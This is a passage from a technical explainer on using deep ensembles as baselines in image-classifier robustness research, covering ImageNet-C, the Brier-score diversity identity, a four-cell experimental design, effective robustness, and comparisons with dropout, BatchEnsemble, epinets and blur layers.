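# Ensemble baselines in robustness research: separating added capacity from invariance

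## What an ensemble baseline controls for

In machine learning, an ensemble baseline compares a new method with the averaged predictions of several ordinary models. Researchers use it mainly to study robustness, which is how well a model's accuracy holds up when its inputs differ from its training data. Papers in this field often propose a change to a neural network, test the changed network on unfamiliar data and report a gain in accuracy. The change is meant to do something specific, such as make the network ignore graininess in photographs, but it also tends to make the network larger, slower or noisier. Any of these side effects can raise accuracy even if the intended mechanism does nothing. An ensemble of ordinary models is also larger and slower but lacks the mechanism, so its score gives an idea of how much the side effects contribute to the gain.

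The *standard model* is the unmodified network, trained in the ordinary way to minimise the average error on the training examples (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). A *robustness layer* is a component that researchers add to the standard model, or substitute for part of it, to make its predictions more reliable when inputs change. A number called the *seed* fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Networks trained from different seeds agree on most inputs and disagree on some. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use the usual definition of a *deep ensemble*: several copies of the same architecture, trained with only the seed changed, whose predicted probabilities for each class are averaged. Each copy is a *member*.

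Test data are *in-distribution* (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from a different one. The difference between training data and test data is the *distribution shift*. *Invariance* means that a prediction stays the same when an irrelevant feature of the input changes. It is a special case of *equivariance*, which means that an output changes in a fixed, corresponding way when the input changes. For example, if a scan rotates, the outline that a network draws around a tumour should rotate with it, and the diagnosis should stay the same.

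In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) put a new block in front of a convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier. The block simulates the visual processing that happens before signals reach the brain's cortex. On images with common defects, the relative gain in robustness over the standard model was 12.3% for the new network and 18.5% for a version that also simulates the first stage of the visual cortex. Accuracy on clean images fell a little. The block may well make the network less sensitive to the defects, but comparing one network that has the block with one that doesn't cannot establish this, because other things may have changed too.

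The new block may add parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and so raise the network's *capacity*, which is loosely the range of functions it can represent. Most papers use the parameter count as a proxy for capacity. The block may also lengthen training and increase inference compute, the arithmetic needed for each prediction. It can increase compute with hardly any new parameters, because a convolution applies the same few weights at every position in the image.

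Some layers, such as the VOneBlock that Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, inject neuron-like random noise. Training with noise gives the network a slightly different version of each image on every pass, which works somewhat like extra training data. Averaging the network's outputs over several noisy runs on the same image makes a small ensemble out of a single network.

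Differences in tuning effort are harder to see. The designers of a layer may spend weeks on its settings but take the standard model's settings from an old recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a deliberately small body of text and found that the best weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was 30 times the customary value for their most oversized models. At the customary value, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but with proper tuning the larger model did better. Any new method compared with the customary recipe would have had an unfair advantage because the baseline was poorly tuned.

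### The common-corruption benchmark

Claims about robustness to corrupted images mostly rest on one family of test sets. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 algorithmic corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Three add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each has five severities, and the resulting 75 corrupted versions of the validation set are known as ImageNet-C. Networks should be trained on clean images, with the corrupted ones used only for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four more corruptions for tuning, which do not count towards the score.

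To combine the results they add up a network's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ of a corruption $c$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and ResNet-50, a standard later network, scores 76.7%.

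Increasing a network's size can by itself substantially lower its mean corruption error (mCE). Replacing DenseNet-121 with the larger DenseNet-161 cut the mCE from 73.4% to 66.4%, and replacing ResNeXt-50 with ResNeXt-101 cut it from 68.2% to 62.2%. Nothing in the larger networks is designed to make them invariant to snow or blur. A new layer that lowers the mCE by six points therefore appears to do no more than a larger network would.

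Part of this improvement comes from better accuracy in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative mCE, which measures how far each error rate rises above the network's error on clean images. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, so it makes fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because it makes fewer errors everywhere. But the two larger networks also improve on the relative measure (92.8% to 84.6%, and 88.6% to 80.1%), so clean accuracy does not explain the whole benefit of size.

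Smaller versions of the benchmark, such as CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, take much less compute to run. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the same work, found that results on corrupted 32 by 32 pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Artificial corruptions are also not a substitute for natural shifts, such as a new set of photographs collected by other people. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones.

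### Why averaging helps

Averaging the predictions of several networks improves them for a reason that has nothing to do with images. The cleanest case is the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Let $f_i$ be the list of probabilities that member $i$ gives to the classes, and let $e$ be the list with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The member's score is $\lVert f_i-e\rVert^2$, and lower is better. It improves when a model is right more often, and also when its *calibration* improves, meaning the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. With $\bar f$ for the average of the $M$ members' predictions,

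$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert f_i-e\rVert^2=\lVert\bar f-e\rVert^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert f_i-\bar f\rVert^2$$

The left side is the members' mean score. On the right stand the ensemble's score and the variance of the members' predictions around their average. To prove it, write $f_i-e$ as $(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-e)$ and expand the square; the cross term disappears because the deviations from an average sum to zero. Since a variance is never negative, the ensemble never scores worse than its members do on average. (Abe and colleagues print this identity with a reversed sign in their main text and correctly in their appendix.)

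Suppose there are two classes, and three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the true class. Each member is off by the same amount on both classes, so their scores are 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 and 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, with a mean of 0.44. The ensemble assigns the true class the average probability, 0.6, and scores 0.32. The variance of the members' probabilities, summed over both classes, is 0.12, which equals the difference between the mean score and the ensemble's score. Some authors count only one of the two classes, as *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) does for yes/no forecasts, which halves the scores and the variance.

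If all three members instead give the true class a probability of 0.3, each scores 0.98, the ensemble also scores 0.98, and the variance is zero, so averaging gains nothing. The main limit of an ensemble is that it removes only the errors on which its members differ. If every member has learned to recognise cats by the texture of their fur, they will all err in the same direction on blurred images.

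Disagreement alone does not improve an ensemble. Members that give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 differ more than the first trio, with a variance of 0.21, but their ensemble scores 0.50, which is worse than 0.32. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, makes the general point that more diversity helps only if the members' bias and variance stay the same, which seldom happens in practice.

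The identity also applies less widely than people tend to assume. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace it to a 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby and complain that others wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. It holds for squared error and plain averaging. Wood and colleagues prove counterparts for other losses, but each requires its own way of combining the members. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss of classifiers, this is a normalised geometric mean. No such guarantee exists for accuracy, where the effect of disagreement depends on the labels. If three members give the true class 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 in a two-class problem, two of them are right, but the average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. Its Brier score (0.64) is still better than the members' mean (0.75). Ensembles usually do raise accuracy, but this is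 an empirical finding about networks rather than a theorem.

If an infinite ensemble would score $F$ and the variance between seeds is $V$, a single network scores $F+V$ on average and an ensemble of $M$ independent members scores $F+V/M$. Four members therefore remove three quarters of the seed variance, and eight remove seven eighths. Kim and colleagues found nearly the same $1/M$ pattern in language models, using a different loss.

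### The four-cell design

A study that wants to separate a layer's own effect from the effect of averaging needs four systems:

- **A**: one standard model
- **B**: an ensemble of standard models
- **C**: one model with the robustness layer
- **D**: an ensemble of models with the layer, with as many members as B

Suppose A is a single baseline model, B is an ensemble of baseline models trained with different seeds, C is a single model with the added layer, and D is an ensemble of models with that layer. All differences here are in accuracy; for an error measure such as the Brier score, the signs flip. B minus A is the gain from averaging over seeds on a given test set, which takes several times the compute. Most papers report C minus A as their main result, and it includes the effect of every change that came with the layer, intended or not. C minus B compares adding the layer with averaging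 as ways to improve the same model. D minus B is what the layer adds after averaging has removed most of the seed variance from both ensembles.

C minus B gets the most attention, but it is easy to misread. Two hypothetical layers, each added to a standard model with $F$ = 0.30 and $V$ = 0.08, illustrate this. The first lowers $F$ to 0.27 and leaves the seed variance unchanged, as might happen if it corrected an error common to all seeds. The second halves the seed variance and changes nothing else. With four members in each ensemble, the Brier scores (lower is better) are as follows.

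| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that corrects a shared error | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Layer that halves seed variance | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The variance-halving layer looks better when C is compared with A, gaining 0.04 against 0.03 for the layer that corrects a shared error. Both lose to the ensemble B. Only the comparison of D with B shows that the layer correcting a shared error adds more to an ensemble, since it still gains 0.03 while the variance-halving layer gains 0.01. A layer that loses to B can therefore still be useful, and beating A does not show that a layer does anything an ensemble could not do.

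D minus B does not prove invariance either. A larger network can also correct errors that all seeds of a smaller one share, so extra capacity inside the layer may explain D's advantage over B. One remedy is to enlarge the standard models in A and B to match the layered model's size, and another is to measure invariance directly. Hendrycks and Dietterich do this by using short sequences in which an image gradually shifts, tilts or changes brightness, and counting how often the network's top answer changes from one frame to the next. A ResNet-18 changed its answer in 15.6% of such steps while an image changed scale. A network that always gives the same answer would score zero, so the count is meaningful only alongside an accuracy figure.

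Complete sets of four cells are uncommon. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) trained a complete set, with eight seeds per ensemble, in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, though they were testing whether combining different front-ends works better than combining seeds. Each cell also needs repeats, because a single network's score may be due to a lucky seed. Abe and colleagues reduce the number of networks needed by training five copies of an architecture and leaving out one at a time, which gives five single models and five ensembles of four. Those ensembles share most of their members, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty.

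### How well an ensemble stands in for capacity

An ensemble is an imperfect control for capacity, though people often describe it as a capacity control. Four members have four times the parameters of one and take four times the computation, but they are trained independently. Their training doesn't fit one richer function to the data, as happens when a single network grows, and averaging them mainly removes variance between seeds.

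An ensemble is sometimes equivalent to a single larger model. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied random-feature models, which are effectively neural networks in which only the last layer learns. When each member has more features than there are training examples, and training uses no penalty on large weights, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a small penalty, the difference between their predictions grows at most in proportion to the penalty. At realistic sizes, an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features have nearly the same error. Dern and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small neural networks trained on 12,000 examples of housing data. The equivalence fails when members have fewer features than there are training examples, because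 averaging then acts as a form of regularisation.

Unlike random-feature models, real networks learn their features, and ensembling them can reduce loss further than added capacity alone. Kim and colleagues fixed their training text at 200 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and fitted a curve to the loss of increasingly large single models. The curve levels off at 3.43. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than that, and its loss would approach 3.34 as more such models were added. The 3.43 figure is extrapolated from four model sizes, but it varied by no more than 0.02 between seeds. To explain the result, Kim and colleagues cite earlier theory in which a single network tends to learn one of several useful features, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

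In their work, the best settings for a single model were not the best for an ensemble member. Members that trained for longer with less weight decay overfitted more individually but lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. A cell B made from standard models with their usual settings therefore understates what an ensemble can reach. If the members train on transformed data, the ensemble can also become equivariant, and it then has the mechanism it should control for.

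It seems safest to treat B as a control for seed averaging that uses a known amount of compute. How much it also controls for capacity depends on the models and the amount of data.

### Kinds of matching

A *matched comparison* gives two systems an equal amount of some resource, and the result can depend on which resource is matched. Matching by parameters compares an ensemble of four networks with a single network four times the size of each member. Matching by training compute compares the ensemble with a single network that used as much arithmetic in training, either because it is larger or because it trained for longer. Matching by inference compute equalizes the arithmetic needed for a prediction, which for an ensemble is the sum over its members. In Kim and colleagues' language models, inference compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so matching by either gives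 nearly the same comparison. The two comparisons differ for a layer that reuses a few weights many times, or one that needs several noisy passes per image.

The budget can also be memory. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that, once the budget is large enough, splitting one network into several thinner, independent ones improves performance without adding parameters.

The four cells as they stand do not match B and C on any of these. B usually has several times the parameters and computation of C, so a win for C is a stronger result than it would be with equal budgets, but a loss may be due to C's smaller budget.

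Matching by ID accuracy equates the models' results rather than their resources. It needs a standard model exactly as accurate on ordinary data as the new one, and often nobody has trained such a model.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues found a way around this. They plotted 78 standard ImageNet models with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. On a logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range near 0% and 100%, the points lie close to a straight line. The line gives the OOD accuracy $\beta(x)$ to expect from a standard model with ID accuracy $x$, including accuracies that no existing model has. *Effective robustness* is the distance of a model $f$ above the line:

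$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

They pair it with *relative robustness*, the plain change in OOD accuracy from the standard model to the modified one.

In a hypothetical example, standard models with 70% ID accuracy reach 40% OOD accuracy on a shifted test set, and each additional point of ID accuracy is associated with another 1.5 points of OOD accuracy.

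| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Expected from the line | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 | – |
| Ensemble | 74 | 46 | 46 | 0 | +6 |
| Model with layer X | 70 | 46 | 40 | +6 | +6 |
| Model with layer Y | 60 | 30 | 25 | +5 | −10 |

The ensemble and layer X reach the same OOD accuracy for different reasons. The ensemble is more accurate on both the original and the shifted data, and its gain on shifted data is what any equally accurate standard model would show. Abe and colleagues found that real ensembles do fall on the line. Layer X helps specifically under the shift, as one would hope to see from invariance. Layer Y has positive effective robustness but is still a poor choice, because it classifies fewer shifted images correctly than the model it replaces. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout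 Fine-Tuning* (2021) also emphasizes the difference between effective robustness and absolute accuracy. Cases like Y occur in practice. On a test of small changes between video frames, Taori and colleagues measured an average effective robustness of 6.7 points for networks trained to resist adversarial attack, while the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models among them averaged minus 8.5.

Some interventions only move a model along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites experiments in which randomly removing training data lowered both accuracies but left effective robustness unchanged. It uses this result to rule out the quantity of training data as the source of CLIP's robustness.

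Effective robustness is only as reliable as the fitted line it is measured against, and each line applies to a particular pair of test sets. The fit is almost perfect between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a later replication of its test set ($r^2$ = 1.00), and looser between ImageNet and a set of video frames ($r^2$ = 0.83). For ImageNet-A, a collection of images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, the line bends sharply at that network's own accuracy. Taori and colleagues caution that under other shifts the trend may also depend on the architecture, so researchers studying corrupted images have to fit a new line before they can claim effective robustness on them. The choice of in-distribution (ID) test set matters as much when models were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares 36 networks trained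 on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, another image collection, and no single test set is in-distribution for both groups.

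## Uncertainty methods tested on corrupted images

Deep ensembles became the baseline to beat in robustness research through work on a related problem, getting neural networks to produce reliable probabilities. A network may assign 95% probability to its top answers and still be wrong on far more than 5% of them. In the 2010s the leading remedy was the *Bayesian neural network*, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set and averages its predictions over weights drawn from that distribution. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so researchers used approximations. One of the easiest was Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this at test time and averages the predictions from several passes over the same input.

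Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, noted that dropout can be interpreted as averaging over many networks that share weights, and asked how well separate networks would do. They used the deep ensemble described earlier, training every member on all the data. They recommend five members and a loss that rewards predicting the true probabilities, such as cross-entropy or the Brier score. Training each member on its own random resample of the data, as is common in other ensembles, made results worse because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

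On two datasets of digit images, ensembles beat dropout with the same number of passes. On ImageNet, where Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested only ensembles, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. The Brier scores from the same test closely follow the $F+V/M$ rule. Summed over classes, they are 0.317 for one network and 0.294 for two, which implies $F$ = 0.271 and $V$ = 0.046. With these values, the rule predicts 0.280 for five networks and 0.276 for ten, and the measured scores are 0.280 and 0.275.

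The recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds training images slightly altered to increase the network's error. It helped a single network on photographs of house numbers, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Testing the step only on a single network would therefore have overstated its benefit to an ensemble.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on inputs from classes absent from the training data, such as letters shown to a network trained on digits. Ensembles spread their probabilities over more classes on these inputs than dropout did. Blurred or noisy images of known classes are a different test, and the first large comparison on them came three years later.

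### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the main methods on data that moved away from the training data in steps. Lakshminarayanan was one of the authors. Besides the standard model, they tested:

- **Temperature scaling**, which divides a trained network's raw class scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence. Researchers choose it on held-out ID data, and it never changes which class comes first, so accuracy stays the same.
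- **Dropout** in its Monte Carlo form.
- **Stochastic variational inference**, an approximate Bayesian method that learns a mean and a spread for each weight.
- **Last-layer versions** of dropout and variational inference, which make only the final layer random and so cost little.
- **Deep ensembles** of ten networks.

The ensemble needed ten times the storage and training of a standard model, but dropout needed more computation at test time because it used 128 passes per photograph. An automated search tuned the settings of every method, including the standard model, on all datasets except ImageNet, which reduces the risk that a poorly tuned baseline explains the results.

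Ovadia and colleagues shifted each type of data differently. They rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways by growing amounts. They applied 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, at all five severities, to ImageNet and to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. They also trained a text classifier on posts from ten newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten others.

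They measured calibration mainly with the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $N$ predictions into buckets $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bucket by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

A bucket with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70% has a gap of 0.20. A network can get a perfect ECE without being useful, for instance by always predicting the class frequencies, so the Brier score is also needed. The table gives medians over all the corrupted versions of each test set, along with the upper quartile of the ECE. Lower values are better for every measure.

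| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier | ECE | ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet: Brier | ECE | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
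| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method lost accuracy and calibration as the corruption grew. Ensembles kept the highest accuracy on both image datasets and had the best Brier scores. Their lead in calibration was largest on the harder corruptions. Dropout came close on CIFAR-10 and had a marginally better median ECE there, but on ImageNet its Brier score was worse than the standard model's. The last-layer methods improved results on CIFAR-10 little or not at all. Variational inference has no ImageNet results because Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on large datasets.

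Temperature scaling shows most clearly why good calibration on ID data is not enough. On the mildest quarter of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, its ECE was at most 0.022, against 0.031 for the ensemble. At the upper quartile, its ECE was 0.180, against 0.110 for the ensemble. On the advertising data, the median Brier score was slightly worse with temperature scaling (0.391) than without it (0.385). The temperature corrects for the network's overconfidence on ordinary images. Corruption makes the network wrong more often without lowering its confidence to match, and a fixed temperature cannot adjust for that. An ensemble's confidence drops when its members disagree, without anyone having to set the size of the drop in advance.

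Ovadia and colleagues also varied the ensemble size and found that results on CIFAR-10 kept improving up to 50 members, though five gave most of the benefit. This is expected for the Brier score, since under the $F+V/M$ rule five members give about 82% of the improvement that 50 would. Later studies could therefore use four or five members without weakening the baseline much.

One experiment tested whether size alone explained the ensemble's lead by doubling the number of filters in the standard and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. This suggests that size alone doesn't explain the lead, but doubling the filters gives a network only about four times the weights, while the ensemble has ten times, so the test doesn't rule out that a larger single network could do as well.

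The ensemble was not the best method in every test. On shifted handwritten digits, variational inference had the worst accuracy on ordinary test images but the best Brier score once the shift was large. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble when more than 60% of the categorical entries were random. In a further test, Ovadia and colleagues mixed DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were right.

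### Counting in independent networks

Ensembles take more compute to train than single networks, and many methods are meant to provide the same benefit with less. These methods are hard to compare because a gain of 0.02 in some score may be large on one dataset and trivial on another. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring each method by its *deep ensemble equivalent* (DEE), the number of independently trained networks an ensemble needs to match the method's test performance.

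They measure performance by the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Since this depends heavily on temperature, and a poor temperature can reorder the methods, they first give every method its best one. They split the test set at random, choose the temperature on one half, score the other half, swap, and average over five such splits. The result is the *calibrated log-likelihood*, or CLL. For a method $m$ that averages $k$ predictions,

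$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge 1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l)\ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

where $\mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l)$ is the score of a deep ensemble of $l$ networks. Straight lines between the whole numbers fill in the fractions.

A snapshot ensemble comes from one long training run in which the learning rate repeatedly falls and jumps back up, with a copy of the weights saved at each low point. On ImageNet, an average over 50 saved copies had a negative CLL of 0.830 (lower is better), compared with 0.935 for a single network and 0.823 for five independent networks. By interpolation, the 50 copies were equivalent to 4.2 independent networks on this metric.

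Most other methods did worse. On ImageNet, 50 samples from variational inference matched a deep ensemble of 1.2 networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 100 dropout passes matched 1.1 to 1.5 networks, depending on the architecture. Ashukha and colleagues think the weak methods explore variations on one solution, while independent training runs reach different ones. Snapshot ensembles move between solutions and did much better on the CIFAR datasets, where 100 copies matched 6.2 to 100 networks. Snapshot ensembles and similar methods needed two to five times less training than a deep ensemble of equal quality, but up to 25 times more computation per prediction.

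The score of 100 is for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, where about 70 snapshots already matched 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks were undertrained, which would inflate the score.

*Test-time augmentation* runs a network on several randomly cropped and mirrored copies of an image and averages the predictions. With 50 copies, one ResNet-50 reached a negative CLL of 0.805 on ImageNet, the same score as ten independent networks that each processed the image once. It needed five times as many passes but no extra training or parameters.

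All of these scores are for ID data, as Ashukha and colleagues note, so they do not settle claims about OOD performance. The ranking can change as the shift grows, as it did for variational inference on the handwritten digits. One could apply the formula to a corrupted test set, but choosing the best temperature would require labelled images with the same corruption, which a deployed system would seldom have. Choosing it this way would also remove the failure that Ovadia and colleagues found in temperature scaling when the temperature was set on clean images and tested on corrupted ones.

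### BatchEnsemble

Some methods try to fit the members into one network. BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, keeps one shared weight matrix $W$ for each layer and gives each member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, that rescale its rows and columns:

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

The circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need 4 × 512² = 1,048,576 weights. BatchEnsemble needs 512² + 4 × 1,024 = 266,240, barely more than one network. It can also compute all four predictions in one batch.

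Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, 2026) tested whether BatchEnsemble's members behave like an ensemble. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and gave each ensemble method four members or passes. They tested the networks on clean images, corrupted images at the highest severity, and house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. For the house numbers, they report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than a random house number (0.5 is chance). They measured disagreement between members with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members make the same prediction.

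| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.323 | – | 0.893 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 | 0.888 |

BatchEnsemble is close to the standard model in every column. Its members hardly disagree even on badly corrupted images, so averaging their predictions changes little. The deep ensemble's members disagree nearly five times as much on corrupted images as on clean ones (0.176 against 0.037), which lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction.

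Zamyatin and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits to compare ensemble members directly. BatchEnsemble's members gave nearly identical answers on ordinary, corrupted and unrelated images, and their weights pointed in almost the same direction. Independently trained members differed in both respects. BatchEnsemble's formula partly explains the similarity, since rescaling rows and columns can reach only a tiny subset of the weights available to separate networks. Because even a small subset could contain very different functions, the measured disagreement is better evidence than this argument. A variant that rescaled the convolution filters themselves raised disagreement on corrupted images to 0.039, but accuracy fell to 52.1%.

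BatchEnsemble also reduced training time by less than it reduced the parameter count, relative to the deep ensemble. When every member was trained on every training image, BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a standard model.

Wen and colleagues had reported better results with wider networks trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data, where Zamyatin and colleagues used 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale, and suggest that much of the original gain came from larger capacity. They did not repeat the original settings, so their conclusion applies to small networks with short training. They closely reproduced the 2019 results for the standard model, dropout and the deep ensemble. In the table, dropout matched the ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images with a quarter of the parameters, and the ensemble's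 clear advantage was in calibration.

### The epinet

The epinet is the main counterexample to the pattern of cheap substitutes losing to real ensembles. Osband and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a small network attached to a large one that has already finished training. Its inputs are the image, the large network's last-layer features and a random vector $z$, called the epistemic index, and its output is added to the large network's class scores:

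$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma(\phi(x),z)$$

Here $\mu$ is the large base network, $\phi(x)$ stands for the image and features, and $\sigma$ is the epinet. One part of the epinet learns and another keeps its random initial weights. Different values of $z$ give different predictions, much as different ensemble members do. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) averages over 1,000 values of $z$. This is practical because the epinet is several orders of magnitude smaller than the base network, which doesn't depend on $z$ and so runs only once per image.

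Lu and colleagues compared single ResNets with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers, epinets attached to each of these, and ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 ResNet-50s. They tested them on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside the known classes. They report that epinets improved robustness more than even very large ensembles, while using orders of magnitude less computation.

The improvement was large for *joint* predictions, which cover several images at once. Suppose two photographs show the same unfamiliar animal, and a network assigns each of two labels a probability of 0.5. A standard model treats the photographs separately, so each of the four label combinations gets a probability of 0.25. An epinet can favour one label for both photographs under half the values of $z$ and the other label under the rest, which gives each matching pair a probability of 0.5. If a matching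 pair is correct, the loss (the negative natural logarithm of its probability) falls from 1.39 to 0.69, although the prediction for each photograph alone has not changed. Lu and colleagues scored joint predictions in batches of ten images, and the epinet beat both the single networks and the ensembles by a wide margin on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

Most robustness papers measure ordinary predictions, made one image at a time, and the case for the epinet is much weaker on these. On ImageNet-C, the epinet had about the same mean corruption error as its own base network and a slightly better calibration error. Both beat the ensembles as size increased, but the epinets and single networks grew to 200 layers, while the ensembles grew only by adding more ResNet-50s. The advantage over ensembles in corruption error therefore seems to come from the larger base networks. An ensemble of ResNet-200s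 would have been a fairer comparison. ImageNet-A also puts ResNet-50 ensembles at a disadvantage, because its images were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them.

Calibration error on ImageNet-C rose as the ensembles grew, which appears to contradict the 2019 benchmark. Averaging tends to lower confidence, which helps when the members are overconfident but can make the ensemble underconfident when they are closer to calibrated. Consistent with this, a temperature below 1, which raises confidence, improved the larger ensembles in Lu and colleagues' tests. The same kind of adjustment made the single networks and epinets worse on the corrupted images.

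The epinet's accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed below 10%, and on ImageNet-O it was not much better than chance at separating unknown objects from known ones. Lu and colleagues do not present it as a solution to distribution shift. They used an epinet trained without preparation for shifted data and suggest that stronger assumptions, for example through data augmentation, would be necessary. They also evaluated existing networks without retraining them, so their results do not show how much the scores would vary between seeds.

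### Blur layers as implicit ensembles

Averaging can also happen inside a network. A convolutional layer produces *feature maps*, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. Neighbouring values are usually similar, and Park and Kim (2021), in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, treat them as slightly different predictions of the same thing and average them. Their smoothing layer first limits the values to a fixed range, then replaces each one with the mean of a two-by-two block. It has no trainable parameters and goes just before the network reduces the resolution of its maps.

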